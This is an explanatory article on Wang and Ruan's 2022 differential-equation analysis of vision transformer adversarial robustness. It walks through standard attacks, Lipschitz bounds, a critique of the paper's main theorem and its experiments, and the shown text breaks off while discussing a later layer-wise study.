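# Wang and Ruan's Cauchy-problem analysis of vision transformer robustness

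## What question did Wang and Ruan set out to answer?

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and processes them with self-attention, in which each patch takes a weighted average of all the patches. ViTs appeared in 2020 as an alternative to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across the picture. An attacker can fool both kinds of classifier by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness measures how large such a change must be to alter the classifier's answer. In 2021 several research groups reported that ViTs were more robust than CNNs, but did not agree on why.

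In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem* (2022), Zheng Wang and Wenjie Ruan asked whether self-attention is the reason for vision transformers' robustness. They objected that most earlier answers rested on experiments alone, and they wanted a theory describing how a small change to the image grows or shrinks as it passes through the network.

Wang, the first author, and Ruan, the corresponding author, both worked at the University of Exeter. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in August 2022, and it appeared that September at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference that accepted 236 of 1,060 submissions. Springer published the proceedings version, Wang and Ruan (2023), the following March. The subject is close to Ruan's work on verification, the attempt to prove that a network answers correctly for every input in some region.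 Ruan co-wrote *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which covers verification, testing, attack and defence. A British research-council project on offshore robotics funded the 2022 paper.

### Adversarial examples and three ways to find them

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a correctly classified one but gets a different label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a well-known image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Two measures of closeness are common. The $L_\infty$ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

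There are two ways to measure a network's robustness. Verification proves that no change below a certain size will fool the network, which gives a lower bound. Attacking the network and recording which changes fool it gives an upper bound, which is loose if the attack is weak. Wang and Ruan's experiments use the second method, with three attacks that all assume full access to the network's weights.

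The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that says how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on image $x$ with true label $y$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$:

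$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This requires one gradient computation. It works well when the loss is close to linear around the image and less well when the loss curves, because the attacker doesn't recompute the gradient after the first step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does look again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a set $S$ of allowed changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. PGD takes a small step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats:

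$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed point if a step has carried it outside the allowed set. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-7 takes seven. FGSM is PGD with a single step. For an $L_2$ budget, the allowed set is a ball around the original image, and the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from up to 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD.

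The third attack, which bears the initials of Carlini and Wagner (CW), turns the problem round. It has no set of allowed changes. It looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that succeeds, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta)$$

The second term measures how far the attack still is from success. In the untargeted form, where any wrong label will do, the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a widely used software library, defines it as

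$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i(x') + \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The term falls to zero once some wrong class leads the true one by a margin $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between a small change and a successful one. If $c$ is too low, the optimiser can settle for a tiny change that fools nobody; if it is too high, the change comes out larger than it had to be. The standard procedure therefore searches for a good $c$. Wang and Ruan fix it at 1, with $\kappa = 0$ and 100 optimisation steps.

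PGD limits the change to an image to a fixed size $\epsilon$, while CW sets no limit, and much of the paper's experimental argument depends on this difference. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. Under PGD, these are the images for which the attack found no change of size at most $\epsilon$ that fooled the network. A CW attack with enough steps and a well-chosen $c$ will fool nearly any undefended network on nearly any image, so the informative result is how large the change had to be. If an image survives CW with $c$ fixed, it may need a large change, or the optimiser may have stopped short. For their smaller models, Wang and Ruan also set a threshold of 260 for a successful CW attack, but they don't say what the number measures.

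Their labels for the attacks also change. In the abstract they name PGD as an example of a stronger attack, but in the experiments on larger models they class PGD-7 and FGSM as weak and CW as strong.

### The parts of a vision transformer

The first part of a ViT, the patch embedding, cuts an image into squares, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, which turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 768 numbers each. It multiplies every patch by one learned matrix $E$ to produce a vector of length $D$, called a token. The network then adds a learned position vector to each token, since nothing else records where in the image the patch came from. Most ViTs also put an extra token at the front, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information for the final decision.

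The tokens, stacked as the rows of a matrix $z$, now pass through a series of identical blocks, each with its own weights. Every block begins with self-attention. Three learned matrices turn $z$ into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and the output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Each row of the softmax matrix holds positive weights that add up to one, so each token's output is a weighted average of all the values. The weights depend on the image. In a CNN the filter weights are the same for every picture. A ViT usually runs several such operations side by side, called heads, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix; this is multi-head self-attention, or MSA.

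Next comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network that processes each token separately. Only self-attention moves information between patches.

Neither operation replaces its input. The block adds the result to what was there before, which is the residual addition. With LN for layer normalisation, a rescaling of each token, block number $l$ computes

$$z'_l = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{l-1})) + z_{l-1}, \qquad z_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_l)) + z'_l$$

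Each layer thus shifts the current value by some amount, which lets Wang and Ruan treat the network as a step-by-step solution of a differential equation. After the last block, the classification head turns the class token, or the average of all the tokens, into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

### The dispute of 2021 and 2022

The first comparisons came out in spring 2021, and most favoured ViTs. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found ViTs more robust than CNNs under several attacks. They attributed this to ViTs learning to rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns, which an attacker can easily alter.

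Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, attributed the robustness of ViTs to self-attention, whose flexible receptive field lets the network use whichever parts of the picture are helpful. Their main evidence came from occlusion tests. With half the patches blacked out at random, a small ViT called DeiT-S still classified 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while ResNet-50, a CNN of about the same size, classified only 0.1% correctly. Attention maps showed that the later layers focused on the remaining patches. These results are good evidence about missing patches but less direct evidence about adversarial changes, because an attack like PGD alters every patch slightly and leaves none clean. Naseer and colleagues also tested localised adversarial patches, FGSM and five-step PGD, and ViTs were again more robust. But those tests compared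 whole networks, which differ in much more than self-attention.

Other groups looked at how the image enters the network. Wang and Ruan cite Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, for the view that tokenisation, the cutting of the image into tokens, plays an essential role. The citation fits badly, because although Aldahdooh and colleagues found ViTs more robust than CNNs overall, they concluded that better tokenisation might not help against adversarial examples unless a filter cleaned the attacked image before classification. The CW attack, which uses the $L_2$ norm, succeeded about equally often on all the models except the largest ViT, but it needed bigger changes to fool plain ViTs.

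Wang and Ruan cite *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) on the role of patch embedding. Unlike the other groups, Mao, Qi and colleagues took one small ViT, DeiT-Ti, changed one component at a time, and measured accuracy under FGSM.

| Version of DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2 | 22.3 |
| Convolutional patch embedding | 73.6 | 23.2 |
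| Tokens-to-token patch embedding | 74.9 | 25.4 |
| Self-attention limited to local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 |
| Convolution added to the MLP layers | 73.9 | 31.9 |
| Class token replaced by averaging | 72.4 | 28.4 |

Patch embedding matters a little in these figures, but convolution in the MLP layers and the removal of the class token matter a good deal more. Mao and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, who reported that convolutional and tokens-to-token modules raise clean accuracy but lower robustness. This might be because the two groups used different attacks, or because Shao and colleagues compared ready-made models while Mao and colleagues retrained one.

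Two further papers complicated the comparison. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, varied the amount of pre-training data and found ViTs at least as robust as ResNets when there was enough of it. Their attacks could change each pixel by at most one grey level. Among models pre-trained on the mid-sized ImageNet-21k collection, ResNets were more robust to FGSM and ViTs were more robust to eight-step PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues attributed the ViTs' relative weakness against FGSM, the weaker attack, to the single large linear patch embedding at the start of the network. Wang and Ruan later reported the opposite pattern, but they compared ViTs with CoViT, a ViT that uses convolution in place of self-attention, rather than with ResNets.

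The sharpest challenge came in November 2021, when Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies had compared large ViTs with small CNNs and trained them differently. They matched DeiT-S with ResNet-50, at about 22 and 25 million parameters and nearly identical clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 17.8% at a tiny perturbation budget of 0.001, but both scored zero at the usual budget of 4/255. Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on adversarial examples, the standard defence, and DeiT-S scored 40.32% against ResNet-50's 32.26% under the PGD-100 attack. But ViTs use a smooth activation function, GELU, while ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero. When ResNet-50 used GELU instead, it reached 40.27%, almost the same as DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues credited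 self-attention only with improving robustness to unusual or corrupted images that no attacker has designed.

Shao and colleagues defended the opposite choice. They used each model as its designers had tuned it, because a single training recipe may suit some architectures better than others. Both approaches are reasonable. Theirs addresses the networks people actually use, while a single recipe addresses what the architecture contributes, which is Wang and Ruan's question.

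ViTs can now beat the best CNNs even on small images, where CNNs had long led. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, against 71.07% for the previous best CNN. Most of that lead came from using a larger ViT and training it much longer on artificially generated images; a smaller ViT trained for a more usual length of time scored 71.31%. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) still describes research on the adversarial robustness of ViTs as limited, and locates a major weakness in the residual path.

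### The paper's four claims

Wang and Ruan entered this dispute with four claims.

1. ViTs are Lipschitz continuous: the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Earlier work had shown that dot-product self-attention lacks this property in general. Wang and Ruan argue that ViTs have it because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Robustness can take the form of a Cauchy problem, which is a differential equation together with a starting value. The starting value is the image, and an attack is a small error in it.
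3. The first and last layers of the transformer encoder, the stack of blocks, affect robustness the most.
4. Self-attention improves robustness only under weak attacks such as FGSM, and under strong attacks it makes the network easier to fool.

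## How does a differential equation describe a transformer's robustness, and what does the proof show?

Wang and Ruan set up a Cauchy problem in which the image is the starting value and depth in the network is time. Robustness then depends on how far apart two solutions can move if they start close together. Standard theory bounds this distance when the equation's right-hand side is Lipschitz continuous, so Wang and Ruan first prove that the layers of a ViT have this property.

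### Self-attention on a bounded domain

For a function $f$, the Lipschitz condition is that some number $K$ satisfies, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function, it depends on the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives, which measure how each output responds to a small change in each input. The largest singular value of $J$, written $\sigma_{\max}(J)$ or $\|J\|_2$, is the greatest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. If that factor can grow without limit as the input varies, no such $K$ exists.

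Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this happens with standard dot-product attention. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token $i$ then has the output $f_i(z)=\sum_j P_{ij}z_j$. The weights $P_{ij}$ are the softmax over $j$ of $a z_i z_j$, where $a$ is the product of the query and key weights.

Take two tokens, $z=(0,R)$, with $a=1$. The first token is zero, so its product with either token is zero and it gives each of them a weight of one half. Now raise the first token slightly. Its weight on the second token rises at a rate of $R/4$, and because the second token has the value $R$, this adds $R^2/4$ to the rate at which the output rises. The first token's weight on itself adds another half:

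$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_1} = \frac12+\frac{R^2}{4}$$

This is 0.75 when $R=1$, 25.5 when $R=10$ and 2,500.5 when $R=100$. The term $R^2/4$ is the variance of the two tokens. With more tokens, the same entry of the Jacobian still grows with their variance, because the softmax shifts its weight faster when the tokens are further apart.

Kim and colleagues responded by designing a form of attention that is Lipschitz on all inputs. It computes the weights from the distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and it uses the same matrix to produce both. They tried it in a language model that predicts text one character at a time. At a fixed learning rate, standard attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while the new form trained stably at 18, the deepest model that fitted on one graphics card.

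Wang and Ruan keep standard attention and restrict the inputs. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the tokens entering a block lie in a bounded convex set. In the one-number case the entries of the Jacobian are

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_k} = P_{ik} + a\,z_i P_{ik}(z_k-\mu_i) \quad (i\neq k)$$

with an extra term $a v_i$ when $i=k$. Here $\mu_i$ and $v_i$ are the mean and variance of the tokens under token $i$'s attention weights. If no token is larger than $R$ in absolute value, no entry can exceed $1+3|a|R^2$, so the Jacobian is bounded and attention is Lipschitz. (Wang and Ruan's matrix version of this formula has the factors of one term in the wrong order, but the argument works either way.) The patch embedding, the MLPs and the classification head are Lipschitz as well, and so is any chain of Lipschitz functions. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant.

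The two theorems describe the same attention on different domains, though Wang and Ruan present the contrast as one between ViTs and language transformers because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues had already pointed out that dot-product attention is Lipschitz on any closed and bounded set of inputs, as every continuously differentiable function is. Language models don't need an unbounded domain either. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as minor in practice, since the input space is finite. Researchers now usually describe dot-product attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz, with a bound that grows with sequence length and the size of the input, as in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

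Layer normalisation weakens the contrast further. In the ViT design that Wang and Ruan use, it rescales every token just before attention, which keeps the tokens bounded whatever the pixel values. It also bounds the tokens in a language transformer with the same design.

Theorem 1 also gives no value for $K$. Kim and colleagues warned that knowing a function is Lipschitz helps little if the constant may be very large, and that the bounded set changes from layer to layer, depending on the weights of earlier layers. The theorem does show that some finite $K$ exists, which is what the next step requires.

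### Layers as steps in time

The forward Euler method solves a differential equation $dx/dt=\mathcal F(x,t)$ approximately, by moving in short straight steps. At each point it computes the slope $\mathcal F$ and follows it for a time $h$:

$$x(t+h)\approx x(t)+h\,\mathcal F(x(t),t)$$

A residual block has the same form. If $F_k$ is the change that block $k$ makes, then

$$x_k=x_{k-1}+F_k(x_{k-1})$$

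which is an Euler step with $h=1$. Earlier researchers had read ResNets in this way, and Wang and Ruan extend the reading to ViTs, with one step per block. For simplicity they write the patch embedding and the classification head as residual steps too. Neither of these adds its input to its output, and both can change how many numbers represent the image, so the comparison properly covers only the encoder.

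Two textbook lemmas connect the network to the equation. Lemma 1 says that when $\mathcal F$ is Lipschitz, exactly one solution passes through each starting value. Solutions that start from two different images therefore never meet. Lemma 2 limits the error of the approximation. If the slope used differs from the true slope by at most $\delta$, the two solutions differ at time $t$ by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{K}\left(e^{K|t-t_0|}-1\right)$$

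Wang and Ruan argue that $\delta$ becomes arbitrarily small if the steps are short enough, which they equate with the network being deep enough. They concede as a limitation that it is hard to know how deep is enough, and they report that very shallow ViTs in their experiments violate the relation their main theorem predicts.

But depth alone doesn't guarantee a good approximation. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) studied residual networks that scale the output of each of their $N$ blocks by $1/N$, so the steps do shrink as the network deepens. They found that the error can still stay the same size at every depth if neighbouring blocks have very different weights.

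In one of their examples, each of the $N$ blocks adds $\theta^2/N$, with weights $\theta$ that alternate between 1 and −1. Since $\theta^2$ is 1 in every block, the network adds 1 in total. A differential equation also needs weights between the blocks, and the natural choice is to vary the weight linearly between 1 and −1. The weight then passes through zero between blocks, so $\theta^2$ averages only 1/3 and the equation adds only 1/3 in total. The outputs of the network and the equation therefore differ by 2/3, however many blocks there are.

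So the approximation depends on whether the weights change smoothly from block to block. Sander and colleagues proved that gradient descent preserves this smoothness in networks with linear blocks if neighbouring weights start close together and the initial loss is small. For a class of nonlinear residual networks, *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) bounds the gap by a constant times the sum of the reciprocal of the depth and the distance between the weights and a smooth function of depth.

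Evidence from trained networks is less favourable. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, measured how trained weights change as networks get deeper. The deep limit was a different ordinary differential equation, a stochastic differential equation, or neither, depending on features such as the smoothness of the activation function.

*Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) proves that a transformer's layers converge to the solution of a differential equation as the number of layers $N$ grows. The theorem assumes a step of $1/N$ and the same mapping in every layer, so the smoothness is built into its assumptions. Wang and Ruan's ViTs have a step of 1 and separate weights in every block, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

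### How far a perturbation can grow

Suppose now that the differential equation does describe the network. Let $x(t)$ be the solution that starts from the clean image and $\hat x(t)$ the one that starts from the attacked image, at a distance of at most $\epsilon$. Their difference is $\Delta x(t)=\hat x(t)-x(t)$. Subtracting one equation from the other and expanding $\mathcal F$ around the clean solution gives

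$$\frac{d}{dt}\Delta x=J(t)\,\Delta x+r(\Delta x)$$

where $J(t)$ is the Jacobian of $\mathcal F$ at $x(t)$, and the remainder $r$ is of the order of $\|\Delta x\|^2$. The length of a vector cannot grow faster than the vector itself changes, and $J$ can stretch a vector by at most $\|J\|_2$. Hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\Delta x\|\le \|J(t)\|_2\,\|\Delta x\| + O(\|\Delta x\|^2)$$

Next, Wang and Ruan divide by $\|\Delta x\|$. Lemma 1 allows this, since the two solutions never meet and the distance is never zero. The left side is now the rate of change of $\log\|\Delta x\|$, and integrating from $t_0$ to the final time $T$ gives

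$$\|\Delta x(T)\|\le \epsilon\,\exp\left(\int_{t_0}^{T}\|J(t)\|_2\,dt+(T-t_0)M\epsilon\right)$$

The constant $M$ covers the second-order terms. If $\epsilon$ is small enough to neglect them, the bound becomes

$$\|\Delta x(T)\|\le \epsilon\,\exp\left(\int_{t_0}^{T}\|J(t)\|_2\,dt\right)$$

The size of the Jacobian along the path thus limits how much the network can amplify an attack.

Dropping the second-order terms requires the perturbation to stay small throughout the network. Wang and Ruan acknowledge that the approximation may fail for larger $\epsilon$, and that enlarging an image can inflate the $L_2$ norm of a perturbation. Their experiments enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels. If each pixel becomes a 7 by 7 square, the same visible change has seven times the $L_2$ norm.

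Theorem 2 turns the bound into a ranking of networks. Its measure of robustness is the radius

$$\rho(f,x)=\inf\{\epsilon>0 : \text{some } \hat x \text{ with } \|\hat x-x\|\le\epsilon \text{ has } f(\hat x)\neq f(x)\}$$

which is the size of the smallest change to image $x$ that alters the answer of network $f$. Wang and Ruan use a variant, $\rho^\star$, because the size of the final deviation does not settle the answer by itself. A small deviation towards the boundary between two classes can change the label when a larger one in another direction does not. According to the theorem, if two networks $f$ and $g$ have underlying equations with slopes $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$, and

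$$\sigma_{\max}(J_{\mathcal F}(t))\le\sigma_{\max}(J_{\mathcal G}(t))\quad\text{for all } t\in[t_0,T]$$

then $f$ is at least as robust as $g$.

### Why the ranking does not follow

The preprint states the conclusion of Theorem 2 as $\rho^\star(f,x)\le\rho^\star(g,x)$. The inequality is reversed, since a more robust network has a larger radius. The surrounding text and the last line of the proof both imply $\rho^\star(f,x)\ge\rho^\star(g,x)$, so this looks like a misprint.

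Correcting the sign leaves a more serious problem. The proof gives an upper bound on the deviation in $f$ and shows that the upper bound for $g$ is at least as high. It then concludes that $f$ withstands every perturbation that $g$ withstands. This doesn't follow, because the actual deviation in $g$ may be far below its bound, and lower than the deviation in $f$.

The two networks may also have different margins, meaning the distance the final value must move before the answer changes. Suppose $f$ doubles every perturbation and has a margin of 1, while $g$ quadruples them and has a margin of 10. The radius is then 0.5 for $f$ and 2.5 for $g$, although $f$ amplifies less.

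The ranking can fail even when the margins are equal. In an example where the state is a single number, the first network follows $dx/dt=-2x$ and the second follows $dx/dt=x$, both from time 0 to time 1. Suppose either network changes its answer once its final value has moved by $m$.

| | First network, $dx/dt=-2x$ | Second network, $dx/dt=x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 2 | 1 |
| Upper bound on the final deviation | $7.39\epsilon$ | $2.72\epsilon$ |
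| Actual final deviation | $0.135\epsilon$ | $2.72\epsilon$ |
| Robustness radius | $7.39m$ | $0.37m$ |

The first network's radius is about 20 times as large as the second's, but Theorem 2 ranks the second as more robust because its singular value is smaller. Both equations have exact solutions, and because they are linear, second-order terms cannot explain the wrong ranking. The singular value measures how strongly the slope responds to a perturbation, but not whether that response pushes the original and perturbed solutions apart or pulls them together.

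The example also holds in discrete time. With a single residual block and a step of 1, the first network maps $x$ to $-x$, which leaves the size of a perturbation unchanged, and the second maps $x$ to $2x$, which doubles it.

### The logarithmic norm

A different measure takes account of direction. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, use the logarithmic norm, which is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of a matrix:

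$$\mu_2(J)=\lambda_{\max}\left(\frac{J+J^{T}}{2}\right)$$

It appears when one follows the squared length of a perturbation. To first order,

$$\frac12\frac{d}{dt}\|\Delta x\|^2=\Delta x^{T}J\,\Delta x\le\mu_2(J)\,\|\Delta x\|^2$$

and integrating gives the earlier bound with $\mu_2(J)$ in place of $\|J\|_2$. The logarithmic norm is never larger than the largest singular value, so the new bound is at least as tight, and it can be negative. In the example above it is −2 for the first network and 1 for the second. The bounds become $0.135\epsilon$ and $2.72\epsilon$, which are the actual deviations, and the two networks come out in the right order.

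The difference also matters when a perturbation neither grows nor shrinks. If an equation rotates points around the origin at five radians per unit of time, the largest singular value of its Jacobian is 5, so Wang and Ruan's bound allows growth by a factor of 148 after one unit. The symmetric part of the Jacobian is zero, so the logarithmic norm gives the correct factor of 1.

De Marinis and colleagues work with neural ODEs, networks that contain a differential equation by design. If the logarithmic norm never exceeds $\delta_\star$, a perturbation grows over time $T$ by at most a factor of $e^{\delta_\star T}$. When $\delta_\star$ is negative, perturbations decay and the network is called contractive. When it is zero, the network is nonexpansive, and a small positive value allows only moderate growth. Forcing a classifier to be contractive can considerably reduce its accuracy, so De Marinis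 and colleagues aim for a moderate positive value. During training, their algorithm searches for the smallest change to the weight matrix that brings the logarithmic norm down to the chosen level. On four standard sets of small images, including CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers withstood attacks better than conventionally trained ones.

Replacing singular values with logarithmic norms would not fix Theorem 2, because the logarithmic norm also gives only an upper bound and doesn't account for the margins. It also relies more on the continuous approximation. The equation $dx/dt=-4x$ has a logarithmic norm of −4 and shrinks perturbations quickly, but one Euler step of length 1 maps $x$ to $-3x$ and triples them. Fein-Ashley's argument that perturbations decay from layer to layer has the same problem. The estimate in the proof guarantees shrinkage only for steps shorter than $2|\lambda|/L^2$,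 where $\lambda<0$ is the contraction rate and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, and this limit is one half for $dx/dt=-4x$.

### The bound without the differential equation

Wang and Ruan's upper bound does survive in a network with separate layers, and it needs no differential equation there. To first order, block $k$ turns a perturbation $\Delta x$ into $\Delta x+J_k\Delta x$, where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of $F_k$. The block can therefore enlarge the perturbation by a factor of at most $1+\sigma_{\max}(J_k)$. Over $L$ blocks,

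$$\|\Delta x_L\|\le\epsilon\prod_{k=1}^{L}\bigl(1+\sigma_{\max}(J_k)\bigr)\le\epsilon\,\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sigma_{\max}(J_k)\right)$$

The expression on the right is Wang and Ruan's bound with a sum in place of the integral. Wang and Ruan suggest using difference equations, the discrete counterpart of differential equations, to avoid the approximation. Because the exponent is a sum over blocks, a network with twice as many blocks and the same average singular value has twice the exponent. A fair comparison between networks of different depths therefore has to use the total rather than the average.

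Dividing a margin $m$ by the product gives a lower limit on the robustness radius. To first order, no smaller change to the encoder's input can alter the answer. Proving this for a particular image would require bounding the Jacobians at every point the perturbed image might reach, not only at the clean image. The limit is also very conservative. With four blocks and a singular value of 10 in each, close to the average that Wang and Ruan measured in one of their small ViTs, the product is 14,641 and the exponential form is about $2\times10^{17}$.

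## Which parts of the network matter most, according to the experiments?

If the bound predicts robustness well, networks whose layers have smaller singular values should withstand larger attacks. To test this and learn what self-attention contributes, Wang and Ruan compared ViTs with CoViTs (Convolutional Vision Transformers), which replace self-attention with one-dimensional convolution. Each convolution slides a small filter along the sequence of tokens, and several filters can run in parallel, like attention heads. The patch embedding, MLPs and residual additions stay the same.

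A filter of size 3 mixes a token only with its two neighbours in the sequence. After four blocks, information has moved at most four places in either direction, while the patch directly below is 14 places away when patches measure 16 by 16 pixels. CoViT therefore differs from an ordinary CNN, whose filters span both dimensions of the picture, and Wang and Ruan tested no standard CNN. They compared attention with one kind of convolution inside the same architecture, which avoids many other differences between a ViT and a ResNet. They also averaged the tokens before classification, because a class token in a CoViT would receive information only from the few tokens nearest to it.

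Wang and Ruan trained all the networks from scratch on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, because pre-training would have made the comparison harder to interpret. To reach adequate accuracy without it, they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that steers training towards weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. They used no adversarial training, so the results concern undefended networks. The tokens have length 128 in the tiny models and 512 in the small, medium and large ones.

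### The tiny models

Wang and Ruan could compute the largest singular value exactly only for the tiny models. They averaged it over layers and 500 images, and attacked the models with CW and 20-step PGD under an $L_2$ budget of 2. The last column below is their average multiplied by the depth, which gives the sum over layers in the bound.

| Model | Depth | Heads or filters | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) | Mean singular value | Mean × depth |
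|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T1 | 4 | 1 | 81.9 | 39.7 | 3.05 | 10.45 | 42 |
| ViT-T2 | 4 | 4 | 82.0 | 40.7 | 3.9 | 18.18 | 73 |
| CoViT-T1 | 4 | 1 | 84.9 | 49.2 | 8.3 | 9.25 | 37 |
| CoViT-T2 | 4 | 4 | 85.2 | 49.2 | 3.6 | 9.19 | 37 |
| ViT-T3 | 8 | 1 | 83.6 | 44.2 | 4.0 | 7.17 | 57 |
| ViT-T4 | 8 | 4 | 83.4 | 46.3 | 4.8 | 10.03 | 80 |
| CoViT-T3 | 8 | 1 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 7.6 | 6.41 | 51 |
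| CoViT-T4 | 8 | 4 | 86.0 | 51.5 | 6.5 | 6.66 | 53 |

Under PGD, the CoViTs led by about 9 points at depth 4 and by 5 to 7 points at depth 8. Their clean accuracy was also higher, but only by about 3 points. The CW results are less consistent, since CoViT-T2 did slightly worse than ViT-T2.

Wang and Ruan say that these results generally match their theory, because the most robust model has the lowest mean singular value. That is nearly true under PGD, where CoViT-T3 has the lowest mean and came within 0.1 points of the best accuracy. It isn't true under CW, where CoViT-T1 was the most robust even though four other models have lower means. Among the ViTs, the four-head models have much larger singular values than the one-head models of the same depth, yet did better under both attacks. Wang and Ruan attribute this to the wide spread of singular values in ViTs. The standard deviation is 11.66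 for ViT-T2 and about 1 for the CoViTs of the same depth.

A more basic difficulty is that the bound predicts the effect of depth wrongly, though it may still be correct as an upper limit. The sum is about 42 for ViT-T1 and 57 for ViT-T3, so by the bound, the deeper model should be less robust. Under PGD, however, ViT-T3 was more accurate, at 44.2% against 39.7% for ViT-T1. In all four pairs of models that differ only in depth, the deeper model had both the larger sum and the higher accuracy under PGD. Among the four ViTs, the one with the smallest sum was the least robust under both attacks, and the one with the largest sum was the most robust.

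Wang and Ruan describe their average over layers as the mean value of the integral in the bound, but even rescaling time doesn't make the average equal to the integral. If each of the $L$ steps has length $1/L$, the slope must be $L$ times as large to produce the same change in the tokens, which leaves the integral unchanged.

The measured Jacobians seem to include the residual addition, which the Jacobians in the bound leave out. According to the documentation of the code, TrustAI's *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of ViT via Cauchy Problem*, the program takes the Jacobian of each module with respect to its input, and whole encoder blocks count as modules. Adding or removing the residual addition changes each Jacobian's largest singular value by at most 1, so the sum would still be lower for ViT-T1 (between 38 and 46) than for ViT-T3 (between 49 and 65).

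### The first and last layers

Wang and Ruan base their claim about the first and last layers on each layer's singular values. In all eight tiny models, these values were clearly higher in the first and last layers of the encoder than in the layers between them. They argue that the layer with the highest value may dominate the network's robustness. But in the four-layer models, the first and last layers make up half of the encoder. The bound also adds up the singular values regardless of order, so a sensitive layer has the same effect on it in any position. Wang and Ruan didn't alter either layer to see whether robustness changed.

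A later experiment did intervene on particular layers. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) studied ViT-B, a 12-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet. They made 500 attacked images, optimising each until its final class token resembled a chosen target image's. They then compared the clean and attacked images' class tokens after every layer using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The tokens stayed very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8 and diverged sharply in layers 9 to 11.

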